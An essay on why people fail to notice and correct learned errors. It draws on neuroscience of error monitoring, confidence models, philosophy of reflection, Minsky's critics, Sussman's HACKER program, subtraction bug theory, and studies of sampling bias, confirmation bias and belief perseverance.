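Recordings from single neurons in monkeys suggest that the brain may register errors and conflict separately. *Production, Control, and Visual Guidance of Saccadic Eye Movements* describes monkeys that had to look at a target unless they were given a signal to stop. Some neurons in the anterior cingulate became active after errors, as did some in the supplementary eye field, a frontal area that helps control eye movements. Of the two areas, only the supplementary eye field had neurons that became active after a monkey successfully withheld a partly prepared movement. Such a trial involves conflict but no error, so the theory that the anterior cingulate detects conflict predicts a response there too.

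Michelet, Bioulac and colleagues (2009), in *Single Medial Prefrontal Neurons Cope with Error*, found neurons in the anterior cingulate that responded more strongly to a warning stimulus after an error than after a success. The stronger response was associated with a lower rate of later errors. But not every area involved in movement carries such signals. In *Neuronal activity in posterior parietal cortex area LIP is not sufficient*, only 4 of 42 movement neurons in a parietal area became more active after monkeys failed to stop, and only 8 did when the monkeys stopped in time. The anterior cingulate seems to help monitor performance, but its neurons fit a theory that it detects errors at least as well as a theory that it detects conflict.

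### Worse than expected

Holroyd and Coles proposed that the negativity reflects a *prediction error*, a signal that events are worse than expected, which originates in the basal ganglia. As Fleming and Daw (2017), in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, describe the model, it uses past rewards to learn a value for each combination of a situation and a response. Suppose a person who sees SSHSS expects to earn 0.8 points on average, but presses the S button, which has never earned her anything in this situation. The prediction error is

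0 − 0.8 = −0.8,

and it can occur as soon as she responds, before she receives any feedback.

This mechanism can work even if the correct response never becomes active, but it depends on useful past feedback. Suppose the girl who always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger gets a set of problems, half of which require borrowing, and her teacher marks every answer. She gets half of them right, so if she learns a single value for her method, it will settle near 0.5. When she writes 25 for 52 − 37, there is no prediction error, because her method is worth as much as she expected. The teacher's cross then produces an error of −0.5, but a tick on the next problem produces one of +0.5 and roughly cancels it. The method's value on problems that require borrowing will fall towards zero only if she learns a separate value for those problems.

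### A second source of evidence

Fleming and Daw suggest that people judge their own decisions much as they would judge someone else's. In their *second-order model*, a person acts on one sample of evidence, and another, partly separate sample informs her confidence that she was right. Her confidence also depends on what she did and on how reliable she believes both samples are.

Suppose she has to say whether some dots are moving left or right, and she says "left". She knows that she is right 80% of the time, so the odds that she is right are 4 to 1. Her second sample favours "right" by 12 to 1 and, to keep the example simple, its noise is independent of the first. The combined odds that she was right are

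4 × 1/12 = 1/3,

which means a probability of 25%. She has noticed a probable error, because she now thinks the other answer is more likely.

If the same sample determined both her choice and her confidence, her confidence in a choice between two options could never fall below 50%, because any evidence that favoured the other option would have led her to choose it. In the model, her ability to detect errors therefore depends on how precise the second sample is and how closely it correlates with the first. If the two are equally noisy and perfectly correlated, the second only repeats the first, and she detects no errors.

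The model also predicts that making a decision helps a person judge it, because her action is a clue to the evidence that led to it. Fleming and Daw cite an experiment by Siedlecka and colleagues in which people judged whether a word was the solution to an anagram they had studied. Those who rated their confidence after deciding were better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones than those who rated it just before. This supports the model, but deciding first may also have given people more time to think about the word.

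A person can also be wrong about how reliable her evidence is. In the simulations, small mistakes of this kind made the model overconfident or underconfident without changing its decisions. In a more recent review, Fleming says confidence depends on people's models of the world and of their own minds, which may be inaccurate.

### Why slips are easier to notice

When a competent adult forgets to reduce the 5 in 52 − 37 and starts to write a 2 in the tens column, the correct digit, 1, may also come to mind. If the two responses have activations of 0.7 and 0.6, the conflict is their product, 0.42, and she may stop to look again. The girl also writes a 2, but she has no method that would produce a 1, so her activations might be 0.9 and 0.02, and the conflict only 0.018. These numbers are made up, but the formula gives low conflict whenever the competing response is very weak.

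Practice may weaken the signal further. Botvinick and colleagues cite a study by Raichle and colleagues (1994), in which the anterior cingulate was active when people thought of verbs to go with nouns, but not detectably active once they had rehearsed the same list. Their answers were acceptable, but the formula for conflict gives the same result for a well-rehearsed wrong answer. If Brown and VanLehn are right, the girl first swapped the digits because she was stuck. Getting stuck could have been a useful warning, but she no longer gets stuck now that she is used to swapping.

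Even if she did feel some conflict, more control might only make her apply the wrong method more slowly and carefully. The exceptions are probably learned errors that are not yet well established. VanLehn found that children's bugs often come and go, and a child wavering between two methods could have both active at once.

The second-order model also works best on slips. In Fleming and Daw's simulations, both samples vary randomly around the true state of the world, so one can be right when the other is wrong. But if the girl has learned a faulty rule and uses it both to produce her answer and to assess it, both will be wrong in the same direction, even if there is little noise in either.

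### Kornblith's doubts about reflection

Perhaps she could find the error if she stopped and thought about why she believes her answer. Many philosophers have thought that this kind of reflection makes beliefs more trustworthy, and some have made it a condition of a belief's being justified. In *On Reflection* (2012), Hilary Kornblith argued that the condition leads to a regress:

1. Suppose a belief is justified only if the person has reflected on it and has a justified belief that her reasons for it are good.
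2. Her belief that her reasons are good must then meet the same condition.
3. So she must reflect on that belief too, then on the belief she forms about it, and so on without end.
4. Nobody can complete an endless series of reflections, so if the condition is correct, nobody has any justified beliefs.

If people do have justified beliefs, some of those beliefs must be justified without this kind of reflection. Melis and Blakey therefore argue that rationality is rooted in what people do when they are not reflecting. Requiring only that a belief would survive reflection avoids the regress, because the person then doesn't have to complete any series of reflections. But this weaker condition is of little use if reflection is unreliable.

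The regress also limits what a central decider could achieve. If every belief needed the decider's approval to be justified, the decider's judgement that a belief deserved approval would need approval too. A decider can have the final say without a further check, but its decisions could still be wrong.

Kornblith also argues that reflection uses psychological processes as fallible as the ones it is supposed to check. According to a review of his essay collection *Second Thoughts and the Epistemological Enterprise*, he thinks some of these processes "sometimes act as sub-personal cognitive yes-men", raising people's confidence without making them more reliable.

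The girl's arithmetic shows how this can happen. Suppose she thinks her method is right 80% of the time. She works out 52 − 37 again, gets 25 again, and treats the second result as independent evidence, four times as likely if her first answer was right than if it was wrong. Her odds of being right rise from 4:1 to 16:1 in her mind, and her confidence from 80% to 94%. But she used the same method both times, so the second answer was bound to match the first and should not have made her more confident. Her method is always wrong on problems that require borrowing, including this one.

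Adding back reveals the error only because her addition doesn't share the fault in her subtraction. She could add purely from habit, without thinking about her reasons. This supports Kornblith's view that reflection has no special authority. It doesn't show that reflection is useless, and Kornblith, who calls it "a mixed bag", doesn't claim that it is.

### Burge's case for critical reasoning

Tyler Burge thought that reflection matters for a different reason. In *Our Entitlement to Self-Knowledge* (1996), he distinguished ordinary reasoning, which animals and young children can do, from *critical reasoning*, in which a person recognises reasons as reasons and evaluates them. His argument runs roughly as follows:

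1. To reason critically, a person has to be able to think about her own beliefs and assess whether she has good reasons for them.
2. If she judges that one of her beliefs is unreasonable, that judgement immediately gives her a reason to change it.
3. If she knew about her beliefs only by observing herself, as she might observe a stranger, the judgement would not have this immediate force.
4. So critical reasoning requires some knowledge of one's own beliefs that doesn't rest on observation.

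On this view, the same person holds a belief, finds the fault in it and has to correct it. A conflict monitor's signal, by contrast, can only lead some other process to act more strongly or more cautiously.

When the girl rejects the answer 25, however, she may not need critical reasoning. Adding back shows that 25 is wrong, whoever wrote it, and she can do it by thinking only about the numbers. Burge's case is stronger when the girl corrects her method, because it helps to ask what she did in the units column and why it seemed right. She may realise that she took 2 from 7 because she assumed that the order of the digits didn't matter. She can test the assumption by imagining that she has two sweets and has to give away seven. This gives her a reason to give up the rule as well as the answer, and the same reason applies to 81 − 38.

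She might still misremember what she did, or invent a plausible reason for it afterwards. The test works only because what she knows about sweets doesn't depend on how she subtracts in columns. Adding back is reliable for the same reason, so Kornblith can accept the example. Critical reasoning contributes a way to direct an independent check at the rule that caused the error.

They would still disagree about whether reliability is all that matters. Ambardekar (2024) points out that Kornblith treats it as the only source of a belief's epistemic value, whereas John Stuart Mill thought critical reflection was central to "real understanding". A girl who has memorised the rule for borrowing may answer 52 − 37 as reliably as one who understands why it works. The difference is more likely to show with 502 − 37, where the tens column is zero and has nothing to borrow. The girl who only memorised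 the rule may get stuck again and make up another way past the problem.

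## The mind as a program that rewrites itself

When the girl first had to take 7 from 2, she got stuck, swapped the digits and carried on. Now she swaps them without hesitating. Doing sums has changed the method by which she does sums. On the self-modifying view, most of the mind works like this. The view combines three claims:

1. Thinking changes the procedures that will do later thinking.
2. No part of the mind surveys all the others or has the final say over them.
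3. The mind stores its errors in the same form as its knowledge, so nothing marks them as errors.

More exactly, let *P*ₜ be everything the mind has stored at time *t*. It applies *P*ₜ to a situation *x*ₜ and produces an output *y*ₜ. An update rule *U* then produces the store it will use next time:

*P*ₜ₊₁ = *U*(*P*ₜ, *x*ₜ, *y*ₜ).

In a pocket calculator, the procedures in *P* never change. In a simple learning machine, *P* changes but *U* stays as the designer wrote it. On the self-modifying view, at least part of *U* belongs to *P*, so people also learn how to learn, and can learn it badly. For example, a child who starts giving up on any subject in which she gets an answer wrong has changed what she can learn from later mistakes.

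Someone who believes in a central executive can accept nearly all of this. In the gating model, the executive's control is learned, and Norman and Shallice's supervisory system favours one schema over another without inspecting either for errors. The account does conflict with a central decider, which by definition has the final say, but even a decider need not survey the whole mind. A minister can sign every order that leaves her department without knowing how her staff drafted it. In *The Self*, the artificial-intelligence researcher Marvin Minsky (2005) called this the Pinnacle Paradox: as an organisation grows more complex, its chief executive understands it less and has to trust subordinates more.

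### A veto in many places

Minsky replaced the single overseer with many *critics*, each of which learns to recognise one kind of mistake. *From Pain to Suffering* (Minsky, 2005) distinguishes several kinds of critic by how early they act. A *corrector* acts after someone has started to move her hand towards a flame, which may be too late. A *suppressor* blocks the movement while she is still considering it. A *censor* acts even earlier, so that it never occurs to her to touch the flame.

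Correctors and suppressors slow a person down, because she then has to think of something else to do. A censor takes almost no time. Censors may be one reason some experts work so fast, since the wrong moves don't come to mind.

It seems paradoxical that anything could block an idea before it appears. Minsky (1980), in *Jokes and the Logic of the Cognitive Unconscious*, answered that a censor reacts to the idea's *precursors*, the states of mind that tend to lead to it. It could learn them as follows:

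1. The person has an idea that turns out badly.
2. A short-term memory still holds the states that came just before the idea.
3. The censor stores those states in long-term memory.
4. When one of them recurs, the censor steers her towards one of the other ideas that could follow it.

If every idea that could follow is bad, the censor has to remember further back and act a step or two sooner.

Libet looked for one conscious veto in the last fraction of a second before a movement. Minsky spread the veto over many learned parts of the mind, perhaps millions, which he called critics, and no process has to combine their outputs. Critics can also block good ideas. If twenty of them each block 3% of good ideas, independently of one another, only about 54% (0.97²⁰) will get past them all. Minsky acknowledged that some experts know so many ways for a project to fail that they can hardly explore anything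 new. He suggested that people often switch most of their critics off while they think of possibilities, then switch them back on to examine them. A mistaken censor is especially hard to discover, because it prevents the person from having the thought that would show her it was harmless.

### Leaving the faulty method in place

A censor leaves the method that produced the bad idea unchanged, and Minsky thought this was usually for the best. In his example, a child grabs his sibling's toy, since grabbing is the most general way to get things, and his parents stop him. If he concluded that he should never take anything he wants, he would be helpless, so he does better to keep the general method and add a censor for this case.

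Changing an established method can also damage other skills that depend on it. For the same reason, programmers leave old code alone when nobody remembers quite how it works. And someone who erases a method after it fails loses the chance to find out what went wrong.

A censor is therefore a learned veto that leaves the source of the error unchanged, so the error can return whenever the censor fails to recognise the situation. This suits the child with the toy, because taking things isn't wrong in general, but the girl still needs the missing rule for borrowing.

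### The B-brain

Some unproductive thinking, such as going round in circles, can happen with any method. To deal with it, Minsky imagined a brain in two parts. The *A-brain* senses and acts on the outside world. The *B-brain* senses and acts only on the A-brain. Minsky (1994), in *Negative Expertise*, lists some rules that a B-brain might follow:

| What the A-brain is doing | What the B-brain makes it do |
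|---|---|
| Repeating itself | Stop and try something else |
| Making no progress towards its goal | Review the goal |
| Getting lost in detail | Take a higher-level view |
| Asking more than three "whys" in a row | Hand over to another part of the mind |

The B-brain can follow these rules without any information about what the A-brain's activity means in the outside world. Minsky compared the B-brain to a management consultant, who can assess a client's strategy without understanding every detail of the client's profession.

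The same ignorance limits which errors a B-brain can catch. When the girl subtracts, she doesn't repeat herself, get lost or stall, so a B-brain would have no reason to intervene. It might have intervened when she first got stuck, but the advice to "try something else" could have led her to swap the digits.

### Credit and old habits

A mind that can change how it works could also ruin itself. Minsky argued that no single way of thinking should have too much control over credit assignment, because it could then make itself grow without limit. Suppose a person has two methods for a job, both with a strength of 1, and uses each in proportion to its strength. Every success adds 1 to the strength of whichever method gets the credit. If one method controls the credit and always assigns it to itself, after eight successes it will have a strength of 9 and the other will still have 1. The person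 will then use the first method 90% of the time, even if the other produced all eight successes.

Control over pleasure, pain or basic drives would be just as dangerous. A part of the mind that could switch off hunger or sleep to get on with its work might let the person die of hunger or exhaustion. Minsky suggested that this may be why brains evolved many partly separate systems, with limits on how far they can examine and change one another. He still thought a mind needs some organisation above its parts, because no part much smaller than the whole could know enough about the world to decide well in every situation.

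Even if the mind assigns credit correctly, an old method has an advantage over a better new one. Minsky called this the *investment principle*. Once people have an effective way to do a job, they resist learning another because it is awkward until they have practised it. Meanwhile, the old method gets stronger with use.

Suppose a woman takes two minutes to type a paragraph with two fingers. If she learned to touch-type, her first paragraph would take four minutes, and each one after that would take 15 seconds less than the one before, until she was down to one minute. The first eight paragraphs would take nine extra minutes in total, and she wouldn't be ahead overall until the twentieth. If she always uses whichever method is currently faster, she will never switch to touch-typing.

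This happens as long as the old method is convenient, even if it is wrong. The girl finishes the page faster by swapping the digits than by using a borrowing procedure she has only half learned.

### HACKER debugs its own plans

Minsky described his machinery in words, but HACKER, a program from the same laboratory at MIT, rewrote its own procedures (Gerald Sussman, *A Computational Model of Skill Acquisition*, 1973). It kept a library of procedures, each filed under the type of problem it suited. When it found nothing suitable, it wrote a new procedure from more general knowledge of the problem and of programming, and it could then generalise the result and add it to the library. In *Progress Report* (1973), Sussman called the idea of building a programmer "very seductive" because it seemed to promise "massive bootstrapping", though he set that possibility aside.

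HACKER stacked toy blocks. Suppose blocks A, B and C are on a table, and the task is to get A onto B and B onto C. The program might proceed like this:

1. It finds no stored procedure for the task, so it writes a plan: put A on B, then put B on C.
2. It runs the plan. A goes onto B, but a block can only move if nothing is on top of it, so HACKER has to take A off again before it can move B.
3. It classifies the bug. Preparing for one goal has undone another goal that it had already achieved.
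4. It patches the plan by reversing the order, so that B goes onto C first and A goes onto B afterwards.
5. It stores a general version of the patch, and can then check later plans for the same fault before it runs them.

This is both revision and the addition of a critic. HACKER could do both because it had a record of its own steps and a statement of the goal that didn't depend on the plan. Sussman had also given it the categories it used to sort its bugs. A girl who gets 25 for 52 − 37 has no such statement to compare her answer with, unless she checks it by adding 25 to 37 or someone tells her the right answer.

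HACKER could still store mistakes. If it filed a procedure under too broad a description, it would later retrieve that procedure for unsuitable problems as readily as it retrieved sound ones. HACKER rewrote itself but also had an overseer, a debugging routine that could inspect an entire plan. The program therefore doesn't support the claim that no part of the mind surveys the others.

### Improvising at an impasse

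Brown and VanLehn described a learner who has no such debugging routine. They wrote out correct subtraction as a set of rules, deleted one, and looked for problems on which the remaining rules led to an *impasse*, a step that calls for an action the learner believes she can't carry out. Deleting a rule was a formal way to describe what someone knows when she has learned only part of a procedure, not a claim that she had forgotten the rule.

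At an impasse, the child tries a repair, such as swapping the digits or leaving the column blank. She may also go back to her last choice, apply the action to a different digit, or use an action that worked in a similar place, such as carrying in addition. Rules called critics then filter out some repairs. One rules out a blank in the middle of an answer, and another rules out more than one digit in a column. Brown and VanLehn thought children probably pick up these rules without noticing, from patterns in the sums their teachers work through.

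Critics of this kind check whether the work looks like subtraction, not whether it is right. When the girl writes a 5 under 2 − 7, her answer has one digit in that column and no gap, so neither critic detects an error.

The child also can't foresee where a repair will lead. Suppose she knows how to borrow, but not from a zero, and she has to work out 305 − 107. In the units column she needs to borrow, but the tens digit is 0 and she can't reduce it. She goes back to the units column without borrowing, which leaves her with 5 − 7 and a second impasse. This time she swaps the digits and writes 2. She subtracts the other columns without trouble and gets 202 instead of 198, an error that neither repair would have produced alone.

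### How well the theory predicted children's errors

Before Brown and VanLehn extended it, the theory generated 33 procedures. One was correct subtraction, 21 were bugs already documented in children, and 10 were bugs nobody had yet seen. The last borrows perfectly, even from zero, but works only on the units column, and Brown and VanLehn thought it so absurd that no child would ever follow it. Three months earlier, just 16 of the 33 had been known bugs, so the theory had predicted some bugs before researchers found them.

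However, the theory accounted for only 21 of the 89 different bugs that children had shown, or about 24%, which Brown and VanLehn called a "rather severe" problem. Most of the errors it did predict were real. One of its critics also removed a real bug. Some children leave a blank where they should borrow, but the theory had to rule out blanks inside answers to avoid predicting a much less plausible procedure. Experts had judged which procedures were implausible, and they could be wrong about what children will do.

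The theory may also explain why children switch from one bug to another within days. Brown and VanLehn proposed that these children switch between different repairs to the same impasse. In the theory, the same missing rule does lead to both Stops-Borrow-At-Zero and Borrow-Across-Zero, two bugs that children had been seen to alternate between. If the proposal is right, these children keep the same gap in their knowledge while their errors change.

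Sometimes a child keeps a faulty repair. In 506 − 139, a child who can't borrow from the 0 in the tens column may reduce the 3 below it instead. The same repair fails on 506 − 109, where the digit below is also 0. The theory excludes any repair that fails on some problem, but real children make this one. Brown and VanLehn suggested that problems with two zeros are so rare that a child will have practised the repair many times before she meets one. By then she has "installed" it, and she looks for a way round the difficulty instead of giving the repair up. They left this process outside their theory, but it resembles the investment principle in that the warning comes after the method has become a habit.

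A learner can also acquire a correct method at an impasse. In *Towards a theory of impasse-driven learning*, VanLehn proposed that a learner who gets help when she is stuck generalises it and inserts it into her old procedure as a new subprocedure. Whether she learns a correct method or an error may therefore depend on whether a teacher happens to be nearby.

### Is "program" only a metaphor?

A critic may say that the view is true but uninformative, because anything that learns fits the description. Even a river cuts the bed that directs its later flow, yet calling it a self-modifying program teaches us little about rivers. The critic may add that brains don't contain a list of instructions.

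Calling the mind a "program" is informative if it commits a theorist to stored procedures with separable parts, so that removing one part causes specific errors. Brown and VanLehn accepted that commitment, and their theory predicts a child's wrong answers digit by digit. They also made the theory hard to adjust. Some children answer 7654 − 31 with 4323 because they keep subtracting the 3 after the bottom row runs out of digits. To explain this bug, Brown and VanLehn added a repair in which the child looks to the right for a digit to use. But their rules made every repair available at every impasse, so the new repair also predicted a bug that no child had shown, and they needed critics to block it.

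This supports using the word "program" for subtraction, which children learn as a series of written steps. It is less clear that recognising a face or trusting a stranger also depends on parts that someone could remove one at a time.

Minsky's own proposals are harder to test. He pointed out that knowledge about what not to do "never appears in behavior", and that people can't observe their censors by introspection either. He thought outsiders could sometimes detect censors from what a person avoids, forgets or gets angry about, but other theories could also explain those signs. Singh (2003) writes in *Examining the Society of Mind* that researchers had made few attempts to build much of the larger theory, partly because Minsky presented it in fragments and at several levels of detail.

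Minsky proposed that laughing at a joke helps a censor learn, which would explain why a joke is less funny the second time. But people don't seem to tire of jokes about sex. He replied that the censors for sex may learn slowly. They may, but if the speed of learning can vary by subject, almost any pattern of laughter will fit the theory. HACKER and repair theory make the general approach more credible by showing that such mechanisms can work and can predict some errors, but they don't show that people have censors.

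### Does credit assignment need a judge?

A more serious objection is that a self-rewriting mind can't correct itself without the kind of overseer it is supposed to lack:

1. To correct a learned error, a mind has to change the stored item that caused it.
2. To find that item, something has to compare all the items that contributed to the failure.
3. Whatever makes the comparison and assigns the blame is a central judge.
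4. So a mind without a central judge can't reliably correct its learned errors.

A defender can reply that nothing has to compare the items. Each rule could gain strength when it contributes to a right answer and lose strength when it contributes to a wrong one. If the girl has a separate rule for swapping digits, her teacher's marks will weaken it, even though nothing has compared it with her other rules.

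But if she has only one rule, "take the smaller digit from the larger", its successes on easier problems will offset its failures, just as they would if she learned a single value for her method. Scoring each part of a method separately works only if the mind has already divided the method in the right places.

The score also depends on having a way to tell which answers are right. Here the teacher provides it, and in other cases the world may, as when a tower falls over. Where neither does, part of the mind would have to judge. One of Minsky's rules for the B-brain was to reinforce the A-brain's learning whenever the A-brain does something the B-brain "considers good". This makes the B-brain a judge of the A-brain and raises the question of what corrects the B-brain. Minsky left open whether critics have central managers or critics of their own.

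Such a judge still wouldn't be a central decider, because it acts after an output, on the items that produced it, and need not control what the person believes or does next. The objection does show that reliable correction takes more than many separate critics. HACKER assigned blame well because a single routine had access to both the goal and the record of every step. If a mind spreads that information over many parts, each part may blame whatever it has a record of. Minsky included "superstitious credit assignments" in a list of bugs that affect everyone. Suppose the woman reaches the station at 11:35 and finds the platform empty. If she thinks of the friend who kept her talking, she may learn to avoid him at parties and go on believing that the last train leaves at 11:40.

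## Why learned errors persist and grow stronger

A learned error can persist because it keeps people away from the evidence against it. If the woman who missed her train now avoids her friend at parties, she will never find out that she could have talked to him and still caught the train. An error can also persist when people keep seeing evidence against it, if they learn more from results that support the choice they made. And people can accept that a belief had no basis, yet keep the conclusions they drew from it.

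### Avoiding the evidence

Learners repeat what has worked and avoid what hasn't, so they keep testing the options they overrate and stop testing the ones they underrate. In *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, Denrell and March (2001) called this the *hot stove effect*, after Mark Twain's observation that a cat that has jumped on a hot stove will never jump on a stove again, even a cold one.

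An agent might have to choose between a safe option worth 0.5 and a risky one that yields 1 with probability 0.6 and otherwise nothing. The risky option is better because it yields 0.6 on average. But if the agent tries it once and drops it for good after a failure, it has a 40% chance of rejecting the better option. It then never gets the further results that could correct the mistake.

If the risky option instead succeeds only 40% of the time, the safe one is better. An agent whose first risky try succeeds will overrate the risky option, but it will also keep choosing it and seeing the results. If the agent gives up once its failures outnumber its successes, it is certain to drop the option eventually. It starts one success ahead and must fall one behind, and its lead shrinks by an average of 0.2 per try, so this takes ten more tries on average.

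The same rule often leads agents to reject the better option. Even an agent that starts with a success can reject it after a single later run of failures. The probability that failures will at some point outnumber successes is 0.4/0.6, or two-thirds. More experience therefore raises the proportion of agents that wrongly reject the option, from 40% after one try to 67% in the long run.

Trying an option more times before judging it reduces the error, but slowly. A good option will still fail more often than it succeeds 32% of the time over five tries, and 15% of the time over twenty-five. If the option is poor, each extra try loses 0.1 on average. Denrell and March describe the same trade-off in learners who adapt slowly, imprecisely or with unreliable memories. These learners are more willing to try risky and new things, but also more likely to persist with things that are bad for them.

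People don't always completely avoid what they dislike. Sometimes they just sample it less, and *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) shows that this is enough to produce the bias. One example is a firm that hires fewer graduates from a university after a bad experience with some of them. Suppose the firm scores its graduates' work, and the scores for this university have a true average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The firm hires two graduates, then ten more if the first two average above 0, or one more if they don't.

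If the first two average 1, their total is 2, and the next ten should add nothing on average, so the expected average for all twelve is 2/12, or about 0.17. If the first two average −1, the firm hires only one more, and the expected average for the three is −2/3, or about −0.67. Good and bad starts are equally likely, but a bad start moves the final average further from zero because fewer hires follow to dilute it. Over all possible starts, the expected final average is −0.14, and the final average is below zero 59% of the time, though the bias would fade if the firm kept hiring.

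The firm's only mistake in handling its data was to take an average. A more careful learner, who uses Bayes' rule to allow for how little evidence she has, only partly avoids the bias. Denrell proves that such learners' beliefs are correct on average, but most of them still end up too pessimistic. In one of his examples, half of the options are below zero, but 53% of learners believe theirs is, and 58% do when the results are noisier. The pessimists have seen less evidence, so their beliefs are mild, and fewer optimists with stronger beliefs balance them out. The bias comes from the evidence a pessimist didn't collect, so checking her reasoning would not reveal a flaw.

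### Learning traps

In experiments, adults fall into this kind of trap within a few minutes. Liquin and Gopnik (2021), in *Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults*, showed 42 adults a series of black or white blocks with spots or stripes. The adults earned a star for putting a good block on a machine and lost two for a bad one. Only one of the four types was bad, such as white blocks with stripes. Many adults who had seen a bad block seemed to conclude that everything white, or everything striped, was bad, and stopped testing a type that would have earned them stars. They tried only 59% of the good blocks, and this did not improve over the 16 trials. At the end, 10% gave the right rule, while 69% gave one of the two simpler wrong ones.

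Young children were more likely than adults to learn the right rule, because they were willing to lose rewards. In a later study, the researchers asked participants to predict whether each of the first few blocks was good. When adults expected a block to be bad, they tried it about 6% of the time, compared with about 76% for four- and five-year-olds. But the children ended with fewer rewards, averaging 8.75 stickers against the adults' 11.16 stars, because the game was short enough that caution earned more than learning the right rule.

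Adults may just prefer simple rules. To check, Liquin and Gopnik told people which blocks to test instead of letting them choose. When adults tested all four types, 43% learned the right rule. When they tested only three, which left the simple rule and the right one equally consistent with the evidence, 6% did. Four- and five-year-olds showed a similar pattern, at 59% and 16%. Missing evidence therefore explains much of the adults' error, but more than half of them still failed to learn the rule when they had all the evidence.

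Selective attention can also make learned errors persist. Rich and Gureckis (2018), in *The limits of learning*, found that it robustly led people to form stable false beliefs, even when the researchers intervened in ways that should have helped. For example, someone who has decided that only the colour of a block matters may look at its pattern without taking it in.

A learned method can prevent its own correction in the same way. The girl who subtracts the smaller digit from the larger never tries to borrow, so she gets no evidence that borrowing works. Minsky's investment principle describes a separate obstacle, the awkwardness of a new method.

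### Learning more from some results than others

An agent that keeps trying an option can still misjudge it. In the usual model of learning from rewards, an agent has an estimate *Q* of what an option is worth, receives a reward *R*, and updates the estimate:

new *Q* = *Q* + *α*(*R* − *Q*).

The difference *R* − *Q* is the prediction error, and the learning rate *α* determines how much of that error the agent corrects. An unbiased agent uses the same learning rate for every result, while a biased one uses a rate *α*₊ when the result is better than expected and a lower rate *α*₋ when it is worse.

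Take an option that pays 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, with *α*₊ at 0.3 and *α*₋ at 0.1. From the correct estimate of 0.5, a success raises *Q* by 0.15 and a failure lowers it by only 0.05, so the estimate drifts upwards. It stops drifting when the two changes cancel out, which requires

0.3(1 − *Q*) = 0.1*Q*,

so *Q* settles around 0.75. More evidence doesn't help. After ten thousand tries, the agent will still expect to win about three times in four.

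Palminteri, Lefebvre and colleagues (2017), in *Confirmation bias in human reinforcement learning*, fitted a model of this kind to people's choices. Twenty participants chose repeatedly between pairs of symbols, each of which won or lost them a point with some probability. They learned more from results that were better than expected. They might have given more weight to any good news, or specifically to results that showed they had chosen well.

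To separate the two, the researchers showed another twenty people what the symbol they rejected would have paid. An optimist should learn more from good news about either symbol, but these participants learned more from good news about the symbol they had chosen and from bad news about the one they had rejected. The best-fitting model had only two learning rates, a higher one for results that confirmed the choice and a lower one for results that contradicted it.

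The bias affected people's choices. In one condition, the better symbol won 83% of the time and the other 17%, and after 12 trials the researchers swapped these rates without warning. After the swap, participants with a larger bias chose the newly better symbol less often. In another condition, both symbols won half the time, yet the more biased participants tended to favour one of them more strongly. The samples were small, but both patterns appeared in both experiments.

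The model also shows how an agent could stay with the wrong option while it sees the results of both. Let option A pay 1 with probability 0.6 and option B with probability 0.4, and let the agent learn at a rate of 0.3 from confirming results and 0.1 from contradicting ones. Its estimates will then drift towards these values:

| Option | True value | Estimate if the agent keeps choosing A | Estimate if it keeps choosing B |
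|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.82 | 0.33 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.18 | 0.67 |

If the agent happens to start with B, it will come to think B is twice as good as A. Ordinary evidence will not change this belief, though a long run of bad luck with B might.

### When the bias helps, and when it makes an error grow

The same table suggests why the bias isn't always harmful. An agent that starts with A estimates the gap between the options at 0.64, when the true gap is 0.2. If its choices are noisy, so that it sometimes picks the option it rates slightly lower, the exaggerated gap makes it less likely to choose B by accident. *Moderate confirmation bias enhances decision-making in groups of reinforcement-learning agents* (2024) cites a decade of research that found such benefits for individuals, and reports them for groups too.

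In the simulations in *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Understanding Learning and Choice Under Uncertainty* (2025), agents that learned more from good results than from bad ones chose the better option more often. The relationship was strongest when rewards were rare, with the better option rewarded 40% of the time and the worse one 10%. With learning rates of 0.3 for good results and 0.1 for bad ones, the agents' estimates for those options would settle around 0.67 and 0.25, a wider gap than the real one. The bias helped these agents even though the better option changed during the task, whereas Palminteri's more biased participants did worse after a change. Whether the bias helps therefore depends on the rewards and on the rest of the learner's method, so removing it would not necessarily improve every learner.

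A biased learner's error usually levels off, as the estimate of 0.75 did, but it can keep growing if the learner's expectation also alters the experience. *Social information creates self-fulfilling prophecies in judgments of pain* (2026) considers people who see a cue before a painful stimulus, when the cue carries no information about the stimulus's strength. If a cue leads a woman to expect a pain of 60 out of 100, her expectation might make a stimulus that would normally feel like 50 feel like 55. This is still less than she expected, so her expectation should fall a little each time until it reaches 50.

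But if she learns little from pains that are milder than the cue suggested, her expectation will hardly fall. When a stimulus happens to feel like 65, she will learn a lot from it and expect more pain next time, which will make the next stimulus hurt more. Together, the cue's effect on pain and this uneven learning can stop her expectation from ever becoming accurate, or make the cue's effect grow with experience. Neither would do this alone. If the cue only changed how the pain felt, it would slow her learning without preventing it.

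### When the belief outlives its source

In 1975, the psychologists Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and Michael Hubbard gave people false scores on a test of whether they could tell real suicide notes from fake ones. They then told the participants that the scores had nothing to do with their answers. People who had received high scores still rated their own ability higher than people who had received low scores did. Psychologists call this *belief perseverance*. It probably happened because participants had thought of reasons for their scores, such as being a good judge of character, that did not depend on the scores being real. The effect largely disappeared when the researchers also explained how such impressions can outlast the evidence for them.

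Something similar happens with news that is later retracted. *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures* describes the usual design, which Johnson and Seifert used in 1994. People read 10 to 15 short statements about an event, such as a warehouse fire. An early statement implies that someone had carelessly stored flammable liquids there, and a later one corrects it. The participants then answer questions about what they read and what they infer from it, such as what caused the explosions. They often still blame the liquids, even when they demonstrably remember the correction. This is called the *continued influence effect*. The effect can occur without the automatic acceptance that Spinozans propose, since readers had no reason to doubt the early statement when they read it.

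Researchers measure the effect by comparing people who read the claim and the correction with people who read only the claim and people who read neither. According to *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness*, a correction typically reduces people's reliance on the claim, but often not to the level of those who never saw it. *Vaccination against misinformation* (2022) describes the typical reduction as only slight. *The continued influence effect and situation models* (2026) states that retractions often fail to reverse the original claim's influence, citing two meta-analyses, one by Chan and colleagues and one by Walter and Tukachinsky.

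One explanation is that the reader had used the liquids to make sense of the whole fire, including the explosions and the thick smoke, and the correction gave her no other cause to replace them. On this explanation, she has revised her belief about the liquids but not the other beliefs she built on it, and she uses those when someone asks about the explosions.

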